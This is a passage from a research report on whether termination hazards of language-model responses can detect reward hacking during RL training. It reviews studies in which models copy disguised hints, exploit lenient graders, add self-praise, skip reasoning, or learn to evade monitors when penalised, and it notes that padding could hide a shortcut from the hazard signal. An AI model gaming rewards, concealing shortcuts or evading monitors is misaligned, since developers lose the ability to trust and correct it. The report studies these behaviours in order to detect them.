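where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that wrote the responses. The exponent again gives each token a weight of $A_i/|y_i|$ at the first update. GRPO and GSPO therefore start with the same bias, and Liu and colleagues attribute the different results to clipping. In GSPO, clipping removes whole responses from the update. With their settings, a wrong answer drops out when its ratio falls below 0.998, and a right answer drops out when its ratio rises above 1.0025. The lower limit is closer to 1, so more wrong answers than right ones drop out. The right answers then dominate the update, and among those the division favours short ones. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many responses of each kind dropped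 out.

They also argue that GRPO shortens responses when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. This doesn't follow from the division alone, because the advantages in a group add up to zero whatever the accuracy.

Their own method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by its length, which cancels the division. On validation problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base wrote 3,940 tokens on average after LUSPO and 2,611 after GSPO. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems was 14.7% with LUSPO and 11.8% with GSPO. Cancelling the division lengthened responses here, whereas Dr. GRPO kept them shorter. The training data also affected length. Under GSPO, the image-reading model's responses got shorter when it trained on one dataset but longer when the team added harder mathematics problems. A developer who knows only that a loss divides by length therefore can't predict whether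 the hazard will rise or fall.

### Right and wrong answers on 100 problems

*R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that makes the training responses more varied. The paper reports the lengths of right and wrong answers separately for the first 100 problems in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The early checkpoint had already been trained for 100 steps with GRPO.

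| Mean length in tokens | Early GRPO | Late GRPO | R²PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 211.6 | 212.0 | 204.1 |
| Wrong answers | 281.2 | 295.3 | 281.6 |

Right answers stayed the same length under GRPO, and wrong ones became 5% longer. This is roughly as expected if the loss discourages long wrong answers too weakly, although the loss should also have shortened the right ones.

Cause-specific hazards, described earlier, suit this pattern because they track right and wrong endings separately, and the two changes can cancel out in the overall termination hazard. Suppose 1,000 responses end over two intervals, with 300 right and 200 wrong in each. After training, 400 right and 100 wrong responses end in the first interval, and 200 right and 300 wrong responses end in the second. Accuracy is still 60%, and the termination hazard is still 0.5 in the first interval and 1 in the second. But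 in the first interval, the hazard of a right ending has risen from 0.3 to 0.4, and the hazard of a wrong ending has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1.

If wrong answers are getting longer, wrong endings should shift towards later positions. A lower hazard of a wrong ending does not by itself show this, because the hazard also falls at every position when the model gets more problems right. Separate mean lengths for right and wrong answers would also reveal the change, unless many responses hit the token limit.

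The measurement by Wang and colleagues is too weak to establish any of this. They don't say how many answers were wrong, and they give no margins of error. Their 3-billion-parameter model got about 81% of the whole test set right after GRPO. If they used that model for this measurement, the average for wrong answers comes from only about 20 responses. If response lengths had a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 30 tokens, twice the reported change.

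The average length of wrong answers can also rise because the set of wrong answers changes during training. Suppose a model first gets 25 problems wrong, writing 200 tokens on each of five easier ones and 300 on each of 20 harder ones, for an average of 280. If it then learns to solve the five easier problems, the average rises to 300, although it writes just as much on the harder problems as before. R²PO's loss divides by length in the same way, but the model trained with it gave wrong answers that were no longer than the early checkpoint's.

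*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence that training on wrong answers may have led to longer responses. The researchers trained models with GRPO on only the wrong answers or only the right ones, then lowered the token limit in testing from about 33,000 to about 8,000. On one set of competition problems, the lower limit reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 5.3 percentage points when it had been trained on wrong answers and by 3.8 when it had been trained on right ones. For the larger model, the losses were 3.9 and 1.3 points. The researchers themselves interpret the result as showing that right answers help a model fit its training data.

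### Preference losses that divide by length

Some methods that learn from stored pairs of responses also divide by length. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) works like DPO but without the frozen copy of the model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

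where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response should win. Without the division, long responses would be at a disadvantage, because each extra token makes the total log-probability lower.

*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this solution creates a new shortcut. The later parts of a coherent text tend to be easier for language models to predict, so longer responses have a higher average log-probability. The paper plots this trend for two base models on a large preference dataset. It concludes that because training pushes down the average log-probability of rejected responses, the model can reduce the loss by ending these responses early, without learning what was wrong with them.

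The proof uses the chain rule. The loss falls as the average uncertainty per token in a rejected response rises, and that uncertainty falls as the response gets longer. The derivative of the loss with respect to length is the product of these two negative derivatives, so it is positive, and shortening a rejected response lowers the loss.

Shorter rejected responses would give a lower loss, but training can't change the length of a stored response. It changes the model's parameters, which affect the loss only through the probabilities of tokens already in the data. In some of REFA's experiments, the model generates new responses between rounds, but these are also fixed by the time the loss is calculated. The gradient doesn't include the effect of parameter changes on the lengths of future responses.

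The direct effect on the end token is the opposite. Training lowers the probability of every token in the rejected response, including the end token, with a weight proportional to $1/|y_l|$. The model therefore becomes less likely to stop where the rejected response stopped, especially if that response was short. GRPO has the same bias, which favours long bad responses over short ones.

Training could indirectly teach a model to stop early by lowering the probability of the tokens in rejected responses. Suppose a rejected response continues after a full stop where the model gave the end token and the actual next token a probability of 0.3 each. If training lowers the next token's probability to 0.2 and the other probabilities rise in proportion, the end token's probability rises to about 0.34. In the middle of a sentence, where the end token's probability starts near zero, it would barely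 change. The model could thus learn to stop earlier in texts that resemble rejected responses. But training also makes continuing more likely in preferred responses, so the two effects could largely cancel unless the model can distinguish good text from bad as it writes.

Gupta and colleagues show that SimPO's responses are shorter than those of some other methods, but this doesn't settle the question, because SimPO may only have less of a bias towards long answers. A fixed-prefix comparison would be a better test. Researchers could run the model from before and after SimPO training over the same rejected responses, and check whether the end token has become more likely at full stops before the actual ending. They would also need to do this with preferred responses, because a general shift towards shorter responses would raise the probability in both.

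### Controlling the end token directly

REFA's remedy is to add a term to the loss that acts on the end token's probability. The main version penalises

$$\lambda\,P(\text{end token at } |y|)\,\max(0,\, L - |y|)$$

for every response, where $L$ is the length of the longest response to the same prompt and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If three responses have 100, 300 and 400 tokens, the penalty multiplies their end-token probabilities by $300\lambda$, $100\lambda$ and zero. Because it applies to preferred and rejected responses alike, it is a general pressure to write more, and it would lengthen responses whether or not the proposed shortcut exists.

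As expected, a larger $\lambda$ gave longer responses, and a moderate value gave the best results. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 model trained with REFA had a win rate of 50.7%, or 49.7% after correction for length, compared with 40.5% and 44.7% for SimPO. REFA also learns from several responses per prompt instead of one pair, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the new penalty. In a separate experiment with three rounds of training, the win rate rose from 38.7% to 60.3%, and the corrected rate rose from 37.4% to 52.2%. Most of the improvement remained after the correction, but the growing gap between the two rates suggests that the responses also got longer.

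One of the paper's sample responses shows what a lower hazard at a natural ending can look like. Asked for an email inviting friends to dinner, the SimPO model stops after "Warm regards" and a name placeholder. The REFA model writes the same closing, then adds a second closing, a suggestion to include an emoji, and a note wishing the user a good dinner.

Two other versions of the penalty control length differently. One rewards a high end-token probability where the stored responses end, which made the model's responses shorter. The other takes a token budget $b$, penalises end-token probability before $b$ and rewards it afterwards. With budgets from 128 to 512 tokens, average length moved towards the budget as the penalty grew stronger, but quality fell when the penalty was too strong. The budget version should keep the hazard low up to $b$ and raise it afterwards. A developer who didn't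 know about the penalty could easily mistake that pattern for a model exploiting a length requirement in the reward.

### Is drift from the loss reward hacking?

This report counts a shortcut as reward hacking only if it earns proxy reward. Under a correctness reward, a wrong answer scores zero whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000, so making it longer gains nothing. Growth caused by GRPO's division by response length is therefore better described as a flaw in the training method than as reward hacking.

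The division has the same effect as a reward of $A_i/|y_i|$, so the resulting drift could be treated as reward hacking, with the model exploiting a hidden reward. Gupta and colleagues use the term in a similarly broad way when they call early stopping reward hacking. The broad definition makes some sense for preference losses, which have no separate reward and use the average log-probability in its place. For GRPO, the narrower definition is more useful because developers can't fix this kind of drift by improving the grader, but they may be able to fix it by changing the loss.

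Both causes can also operate in the same run. If the loss makes responses longer and the reward model favours length, the longer responses earn more reward, and training reinforces them for that reason too.

When developers can't separate the two causes, they should report that stopping behaviour changed and that the cause is unknown. They should say where the hazard changed, by how much and for which kinds of ending. They should also list the settings that could have caused the change even if the model learned no shortcut, including how the loss divides by length, the clipping limits, the batch sizes and any penalty on the end token.

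To find the cause, a developer could start two short runs from the same checkpoint, with the same data and reward, and remove the division by length from the loss in one of them. If the hazard changes only in the run that keeps the division, the loss is probably the cause. If it changes in both, the division isn't necessary for the change, but clipping or batch size could still be the cause, so the developer would have to vary those too before attributing the change to the reward.

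## Does a change in the hazard show reward hacking?

Even if a developer has shown that the reward caused a change in the hazard, the model may have learned something useful instead of a shortcut. To conclude that it learned a shortcut, the developer has to accept that the shortcut changes when responses end, that the change is large enough to measure, that honest learning would not produce the same change, and that the change appears early enough to act on.

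### Do shortcuts change when responses end?

Shortcuts that skip work usually change the hazard. For example, the content-moderation models that Liu and colleagues trained at Meta learned to give only a verdict, and the model that Mule and colleagues trained to compare research ideas stopped writing any reasoning.

Other shortcuts only add or replace a few words. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately taught Qwen3-4B several of these. One judge model scored each response against a list of criteria, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the response contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular layout. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. The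 model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7% on a test of instruction following, against 33.3% for a model trained without a bonus.

None of these features requires a response to be much longer or shorter. If the model swaps one word for another, its responses end where they did before. A closing sentence of self-praise might add 15 tokens, which would be hard to notice in 50-token bins. A fixed-prefix comparison could still show that the end token had become less likely where the answer used to finish. But some shortcuts might not affect stopping at all, as in the earlier example of two checkpoints with identical lengths.

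### A length penalty that changed more than length

The hazard can also change as the developers intended while the model gets worse in another way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias in a reward can push the model towards exploiting another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a learned reward model, and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each value of $\lambda$ with four random seeds.

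| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence on open questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell by 15 percentage points under the stronger penalty. Training without the penalty did not cause this drop, so the penalty was responsible. The model's stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

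Lamparth and colleagues suggest that reward models favour confident answers, and that a length penalty encourages the model to drop its hedges. This is plausible, but they didn't directly test whether the preference for confidence caused the change. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy, so the evidence that the model got worse is stronger than the evidence that it was exploiting the reward model's preference. The experiment used only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The accuracy estimate of 41% also has a wide uncertainty range, from 29% to 52%.

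The termination hazard should have risen in these runs because the penalty applied to every token. A developer would have expected the rise and not worried about it. A confident wrong answer to a trivia question can end at the same point as a confident right one, so the developer could not have detected the loss of accuracy from the hazard.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

Developers often check a corrected reward model by scoring it on a fixed set of stored responses, such as by how often it ranks the better of two responses higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can reliably distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that replaced it with another, even if the developer knows the true quality of every stored response.

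Their proof describes each response by three numbers, which we can think of as its length $L$, some other bias $B$ and its true quality $Q$. The original reward is $L + B + Q$, and the correction removes $L$. In the starting model's responses, the three numbers follow a joint normal distribution. As described earlier, fully optimised training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. With normal distributions, this means that removing $L$ from the reward changes the trained model's averages by

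$$\Delta B = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,B)}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta Q = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,Q)}{\beta}.$$

The covariances measure how the features vary together in the starting model's responses. The correction raises quality by $1/(2\beta)$ if longer responses tend to be worse (a covariance of $-1/2$), and lowers it by the same amount if they tend to be better (a covariance of $+1/2$). The stored test responses came from a different source, and the three features are uncorrelated in them, so every score on the test set is the same in both cases.

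The full proof uses four starting models with the same reward, correction and test set. Quality rises for two of them and falls for the other two, and in each pair $B$ changes for one model but not the other. The paper defines harmful substitution as a fall in quality together with a change in $B$. This broad definition includes cases where $B$ falls, as in the proof. A negative covariance between $L$ and $B$ would make $B$ rise, which is closer to what most people would mean by substituting one bias for another.

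The proof also requires the test responses to differ from the starting model's own. A developer who samples from the starting model and knows $\beta$ can predict the effect of training by reweighting the samples. The prediction becomes unreliable when the trained model mostly writes responses that the starting model rarely produced. The fixed-prefix comparison has a similar problem at late positions.

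A second theorem gives the remedy, which is to sample from the models trained with and without the correction and compare their average quality and average level of each suspected bias. These averages separate the four outcomes almost by definition. Measuring true quality is hard, and so is deciding which biases to track, since the model could exploit one that isn't on the list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reports enough to show that a correction succeeded.

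Hazards estimated from fresh responses meet the requirement to sample from the trained model, but they cover only length. They could still reveal more than average length in such a comparison, because averages miss changes that leave the mean the same, as the paper acknowledges.

Measuring the bias across all prompts at once can also mislead. In another experiment, a small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and five reward models each selected the one they scored highest. A published correction for length bias reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones a reward model has to choose between, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reward model's selections fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after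 the correction. Pooled hazards have a similar weakness, which is another reason to estimate hazards separately for each group of similar prompts.

Sycophancy can have little effect on response length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. If training raised the share of endorsing responses from 40% to 60%, the mean length would fall by only 25 characters, or about five tokens. When researchers asked the models separately for a yes-or-no verdict, siding with the person had no reliable link to the length of the open-ended response, but this is weaker evidence because the verdict and the measured response came from different queries.

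### Is the change large enough to measure?

Whether a change in the hazard shows reward hacking depends on how many responses take the shortcut and how closely their endings cluster. Suppose that 5% of honest responses and all shortcut responses end in the first bin. A developer who monitors many bins and checkpoints needs a difference of about four standard errors, as calculated earlier. If 20% of the new checkpoint's responses take the shortcut, the expected difference reaches that threshold with about 100 independent responses from each checkpoint. If 5% take it, about 1,000 are needed, and if 1% do, about 18,000. Sampling several responses to each prompt raises these numbers.

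Clustering matters even more. If the 5% of responses that use the shortcut were spread evenly over ten bins, each of which also contained 5% of the honest endings, detecting the change in any one bin would take about 250,000 responses. A test that combined the bins could detect the change with fewer responses, but it wouldn't show which bins had changed.

Rare shortcuts can be easier to find by reading random responses than from the hazard. If 1% of responses take a shortcut, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But reading 300 responses takes hours and works only if the reader recognises the shortcut, while software can count 18,000 endings unattended. The hazard is most useful when a shortcut is moderately common, ends at a predictable point and looks innocent in a single response.

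### Could honest training cause the same change?

The premise that a change in the hazard shows reward hacking is the hardest to defend, because successful training can also change response length a lot, and in ways that are hard to predict. Runs without reward hacking can show how much the hazard normally changes. A few patterns, such as a cluster of endings just past a minimum length set in the reward, are so specific that real improvement at the task is an unlikely cause.

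In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, Fan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, rewarding correct final answers. Average response length rose, fell, then recovered and settled at a higher level than under ordinary PPO. The trained model scored 62% on AIME 2024. The hazard was probably rising while responses were getting shorter, so a developer monitoring it might have stopped a successful run. Fan and colleagues think the model was refining how it reasoned, although a plot of average length is weak evidence for that.

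Late in the run by Mule and colleagues, responses suddenly grew much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Length then collapsed to nine tokens, just enough for the prediction and the required format, and the reward returned to about its previous level. In both runs, length rose and fell and the model ended up earning good rewards. Nine tokens is clearly too few for any reasoning, but when length first starts to fall, a developer would have to read the responses to know whether the model was reasoning more efficiently or starting to skip the reasoning.

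Sometimes even a full description of what happened doesn't show whether it was reward hacking. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model to propose better ways to train a small language model. An automated system turned each idea into code and ran it. The reward was higher if the small model predicted text better, and zero if the experiment failed.

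The model's reasoning quickly became shorter, while its descriptions of the ideas stayed about the same length. At the start, 51 of 128 ideas proposed one of two simple changes, either swapping one type of normalisation layer for another or averaging saved copies of the small model. By the end, 119 of 128 did. Average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each batch did not clearly improve. Early in training, ideas that followed longer reasoning had more often failed to run, so Si and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid complicated ideas and therefore reasoned less.

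This was real progress if the developers wanted better ideas on average, because the reward came from actual experiments. But if they wanted an occasional breakthrough, as the researchers did, the reward rose without any increase in breakthroughs. The reasoning hazard would rise in either case, but that could still prompt a developer to read some of the shorter responses and soon notice the same two ideas recurring.

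A deliberate length penalty can raise the hazard while also making a model more open about using hints. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a reward that was higher for shorter correct answers. They then gave it multiple-choice questions with hints, much like the quiz described earlier. Among cases where the hint had changed the model's answer, they counted the reasoning as faithful if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. The more the penalty had shortened the model's reasoning, the more often that reasoning was faithful, and about 59% of the improvement remained after they accounted for the change in length. An earlier study had found the opposite using a cruder measure, which searched the reasoning for words from the hint.

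The same training also encouraged a shortcut. When the researchers asked the model to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole result, it often stopped just before the function's old position and left out the unchanged code that should have followed. When they reordered the code so that later parts needed editing, the model wrote those parts too. The hazard would spike at this easily identifiable stopping point, and reading the responses that ended there would reveal the missing code. Whether the omission matters depends on how the user plans to use the result.

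A single alarm is weak evidence of reward hacking because honest training can also trigger alarms. Suppose that one training run in ten learns a shortcut and that an alarm goes off in 80% of these. With a threshold based on five clean runs, the false-alarm rate is about 17%, so only about 35% of alarms come from runs with a shortcut. With 19 clean runs, that share rises to 64%. Both estimates assume that the clean runs are well matched, which developers can rarely be sure of.

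### Does the warning come in time?

There is some evidence that length statistics can change before performance does. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems without an answer key by treating the model's most common answer as correct. The standard deviation of response length fell to between 400 and 650 tokens, whereas it stayed between 800 and 1,500 in a comparison run with real answers. The drop came before the model became less likely to solve a problem in at least one of several attempts. Such a change could have left the mean length unaffected, but it would probably have been visible in the hazards.

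However, Li and colleagues interpret the narrowing as a loss of exploration, in which the model settles into a few rigid templates, and this can happen without a shortcut. They also base the claim on a comparison of two kinds of training run, so it is unclear how often the warning would come first in other settings.

Shortcuts can spread quickly once reward hacking starts. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it started anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On the instruction-following dataset, the shortcut of using particular words started at step 116, the layout shortcut at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. In all but one of the runs with reward hacking, the share of responses using the shortcut then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. They dated the start to when both the bonus and the use of the shortcut had passed set thresholds, so smaller signs may have appeared earlier.

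They also found that a shortcut tended to take hold sooner if the feature already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones. This is a problem for monitoring because the earliest shortcuts are then the hardest to distinguish from real improvement.

Developers can't easily predict when to look more closely, either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models learning to program and found that the start of detectable reward hacking varied substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs. The initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict when detectable hacking would start.

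Sampling more responses at each checkpoint can give a developer more warning, because a shortcut can be detected while it is rarer. Suppose that each training step multiplies the odds of taking a shortcut by 1.1. The shortcut takes about 48 steps to spread from 1% of responses to half of them, 31 steps from 5%, and 15 from 20%. In the earlier example, a developer with 1,000 independent responses per checkpoint could detect the shortcut at around 5%, and would have about 31 steps to react before it reached half. If the checkpoints were 50 steps apart, the shortcut could go from undetectable to more than half of responses between two of them.

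### What if training uses the hazard?

Adding the hazard to the reward, for instance by penalising responses that end suspiciously early, would probably destroy its value as a warning. A model that copies hints could avoid the penalty by adding filler after the copied hint, which would return the hazard to normal without removing the shortcut. More generally, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that penalising the hacks a monitor flags can teach a model to evade the monitor, and that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its success during training.

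Li and colleagues did turn their warning sign into a reward. When the model's answers to a question mostly agreed, each response that gave the majority answer received a bonus of

$$0.05 \times \min\left(\frac{|\ell - \mu|}{\sigma},\, 2\right),$$

where $\ell$ is its length and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of such responses. Unusually long and unusually short responses therefore earned up to 0.1 more than average ones. With the full method, which also trained the model to check its own answers, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 70.0% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% for the basic method without an answer key.

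Rewarding a monitored statistic can be part of a successful method. But after a model is trained with a bonus for varied response lengths, a wide spread of lengths is much weaker evidence of varied reasoning, because the model could get the bonus by padding some responses and cutting others short. A developer would need a different measure, such as the number of distinct solution methods, to tell whether the model was still exploring.

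Using the hazard only to choose between finished runs puts less optimization pressure on it than including it in the reward, because the model is never rewarded for looking normal. But this selection still favors shortcuts that don't change the hazard. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, 80 learn no shortcut, ten learn one that changes the hazard and ten learn one that doesn't. An alarm catches 80% of the shortcuts that change the hazard and also goes off in 5% of the other runs. If the developer discards every run with an alarm, the share of runs with a shortcut falls from 20% to about 13%. But more than four fifths of the remaining shortcuts don't affect the hazard, so the developer would learn very little about the remaining runs by checking it again.

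### What a developer can infer

A change at a particular position is a good reason to read the responses that end there. The number to read depends on the hazard ratio. If the honest hazard hasn't changed, the share of endings in a bin that are new is $1 - 1/HR$. With a ratio of 2, half of the endings are new, and five responses have about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. With a ratio of 1.2, only a sixth are new, and it takes about 17 responses to reach 95%. Mixing in responses from the old checkpoint and hiding which is which helps keep the reader from finding a shortcut merely because they expect one.

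If the hazard has fallen, it helps to read the responses that continue past the position where the old checkpoint used to stop. The extra text may be useful, or it may be padding or questions that the model generated for itself. If the change is spread across the whole response, no single position is especially suspicious, so it is better to start by checking the length settings in the reward and the loss.

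An unchanged hazard doesn't rule out reward hacking. In the example where one run in ten learns a shortcut and the alarm detects 80% of them, a run without an alarm still has a 2.6% chance of having learned a shortcut. If most shortcuts work through wording, tone or false confidence, the alarm might detect only 30%, and the chance would be 8.5%, close to the 10% before the check. Nobody knows the true detection rate, so a normal hazard is no reason for a developer to be less careful with other checks.

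## Other detectors, and how hazard monitoring could be tested

No one seems to have published a test of termination hazards as a detector of reward hacking, but researchers have tested several other detectors, often on models they deliberately trained to hack. Hazard monitoring would have to beat these detectors to be worth using, and the same kinds of training runs would be good tests of it.

### Distance from expert lengths

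The closest published work, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026), tracked how far a model's response lengths drifted from those of the experts it was meant to imitate. Although the title refers to humans, the experts were another language model, GPT-5.1, instructed to write for either adults or children.

They described each response by eight numbers: its length, its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the share of each of five topics. They trained a logistic regression on these numbers to distinguish expert responses from the model's own, then gave the model more reward the more its responses looked like the experts'.

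In the most informative comparison, they first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,000 expert responses, then trained it with this reward in two ways. In one run, the regression stayed fixed and gave longer responses a higher score. The model's mean response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while expert responses averaged 532. By the end, the regression rated the model's responses as more expert-like than real expert responses in about 92% of comparisons, but a judge model preferred them to the original model's responses 58% of the time, down from 79% before training with the reward. In the other run, the researchers kept refitting the regression to the model's recent responses. Mean length rose only to 648 tokens, and the win rate against the original model rose to 86%.

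To measure the drift, they used the Wasserstein distance. For lengths, this is the area between the two survival curves:

$$W = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \bigl|S_{\text{model}}(t) - S_{\text{expert}}(t)\bigr|.$$

The difference between the mean lengths is the same sum without the absolute values, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. Checkpoints A and B in the earlier example have the same mean, but the distance between them is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 intervals.

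With the fixed regression, the distance ended at about 950 tokens for adult responses and 990 for child responses, compared with 170 and 130 with refitting. But the mean length had also moved about 950 tokens away from the experts', so the distance added almost no information beyond mean length. An alarm based on growing distance might also have rejected the better model in the successful run, where the distance grew from about 30 to 150 tokens while the judge's ratings improved.

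Developers without expert responses could instead measure the distance from the starting model's response lengths. This distance is a single number, which is easier to monitor than a whole hazard curve, but it doesn't show which responses to read.

### TRACE

A model's long, plausible explanation can also hide a shortcut. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) for such cases. TRACE is based on the idea that a model using a shortcut can earn the reward after very little reasoning, however much it goes on to write.

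To calculate the TRACE score of a response, they cut its reasoning at several points, for example after 10%, 20% and so on. At each cut, they insert the end-of-thinking marker and make the model answer immediately. For mathematics, they sample five answers per cut and calculate the average reward. For programming, they take one answer and usually use the share of tests it passes. If $\bar R(p)$ is the average reward after a fraction $p$ of the reasoning, the score is the area under its curve:

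$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \bar R(p)\,dp.$$

Suppose an honest model can't answer correctly until it has written 90% of its reasoning, after which it always can. Its TRACE score is 0.1. A model that copies a hint and can answer after 10% scores 0.9. TRACE flags a response that scores higher than the starting model's average.

The team trained several Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one mathematics task, the correct answer appeared at the start of the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. The programming prompts either contained a solution that the model was told not to use or came with a grader that accepted any code containing the word "else". The team identified which responses had used a loophole by replacing the hint with a wrong one or grading the response again with the loophole closed.

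The paper compared TRACE with language models that read the reasoning and looked for cheating. These monitors had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming, and were usually much larger than the models they checked. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints answered questions with and without them. TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 on mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE's F1 score was still above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the mathematics training questions contained hints.

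The monitors' task was hard because the reasoning often looked normal. In a puzzle about a chess knight earning carrots, one model calculated a profit of two carrots, then concluded that the answer was zero, the value given by the disguised hint.

Average reasoning length and the KL divergence from the starting model both changed similarly in a hacking run and a clean run. The TRACE score rose sharply only in the hacking run. This is strong evidence against relying on mean length, at least for this kind of shortcut. The hazards might still have differed, but the team didn't measure them.

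TRACE measures when the reasoning becomes sufficient to earn the reward, while the hazard describes when the model stops. If a model copies a hint and then writes a 500-token justification, its TRACE score is high, but its hazard may look normal. If the model skips the reasoning, TRACE has nothing to truncate, but the hazard should rise early in the response. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned the "else" loophole skipped its reasoning in this way and had to be left out of the comparison.

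The two methods would also raise different false alarms. A model that solves an easy problem quickly and then checks its work at length gets a high TRACE score, while one that learns to skip unnecessary checking has a higher hazard. TRACE also takes more compute, since ten cuts with five answers each would require 50 extra answers per response. Hazard monitoring uses end-token probabilities, which the model computes anyway.

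TRACE can also help identify an unknown loophole. The team sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model correctly identified the disguised answers, but not when the team used the monitor's labels to form the groups. A developer could try the same with hazards by comparing responses that end where the hazard has changed with responses that end elsewhere.

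### Tracking individual prompts

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) looked for reward hacking in the changes between successive PPO checkpoints, using 64 prompts and small models about the size of GPT-2. It counted a change as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while a judge model's score fell. It applied this rule to the averages at each checkpoint and to each prompt separately.

In 3 of 12 training settings, the averages showed no reward hacking but some individual prompts did. In one of the three, the evidence was only a single response. The setting with the most reward hacking had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and 14% of its changes (37 of 256) met the definition of reward hacking.

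Much of this could be random variation. In that setting, both scores changed in 120 cases. In 37 the reward rose and the judge's score fell, in 30 the reverse happened, in 26 both rose, and in 27 both fell. If the two scores had moved at random, we would expect about 30 cases of each combination. Abahana had one judge score per response, and some responses were sampled at random, so random changes were likely.

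The study also tried to predict which prompts would show reward hacking at the next checkpoint. A logistic regression assigned a higher risk to a true case than to a non-case 82% of the time. It caught 79% of the cases, but only one in six of its warnings was correct. A high previous judge score was the strongest predictor, and a low previous reward also raised the predicted risk. Chance could explain both, because unusually high scores tend to fall at the next checkpoint and unusually low ones tend to rise. Response length had the second-largest weight in the regression, although its direct correlation with reward hacking was only 0.08.

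Sampling several responses to each prompt at each checkpoint would help separate real problems from noise. Abahana suggests comparing these warnings with hazard models in future work but doesn't specify what kind.

### Outliers in the reward model

Before a reward model scores a response, it converts the text into a list of numbers, called a latent representation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to keep only the information in this list that helps predict human preferences. They then measured how unusual each response was compared with responses from before reinforcement learning:

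$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

Here $s$ is the latent representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the earlier responses. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the earlier responses varied little. If those responses follow a normal distribution, a developer can set a threshold that only 1% of them would exceed. The share of new responses above that threshold then serves as a measure of reward hacking.

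Across four models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were clear outliers, while most other responses stayed close to the earlier ones. This method could detect changes in tone or content that leave length unchanged. But it requires the special reward model, as Miao and colleagues didn't see the pattern in a standard one. GPT-4 checked for common kinds of reward hacking, so the results are weaker evidence that the method would detect unfamiliar kinds.

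### Testbeds with a known onset

To test whether a warning comes early, researchers need runs in which they know when the hacking began. Four existing testbeds could provide them.

| Testbed | Shortcut | Onset | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten tests | Replace the real tests | About 80 to 100 steps | Yes |
| CHERRL | Include a feature the judge rewards | 68 to 478 steps | Yes |
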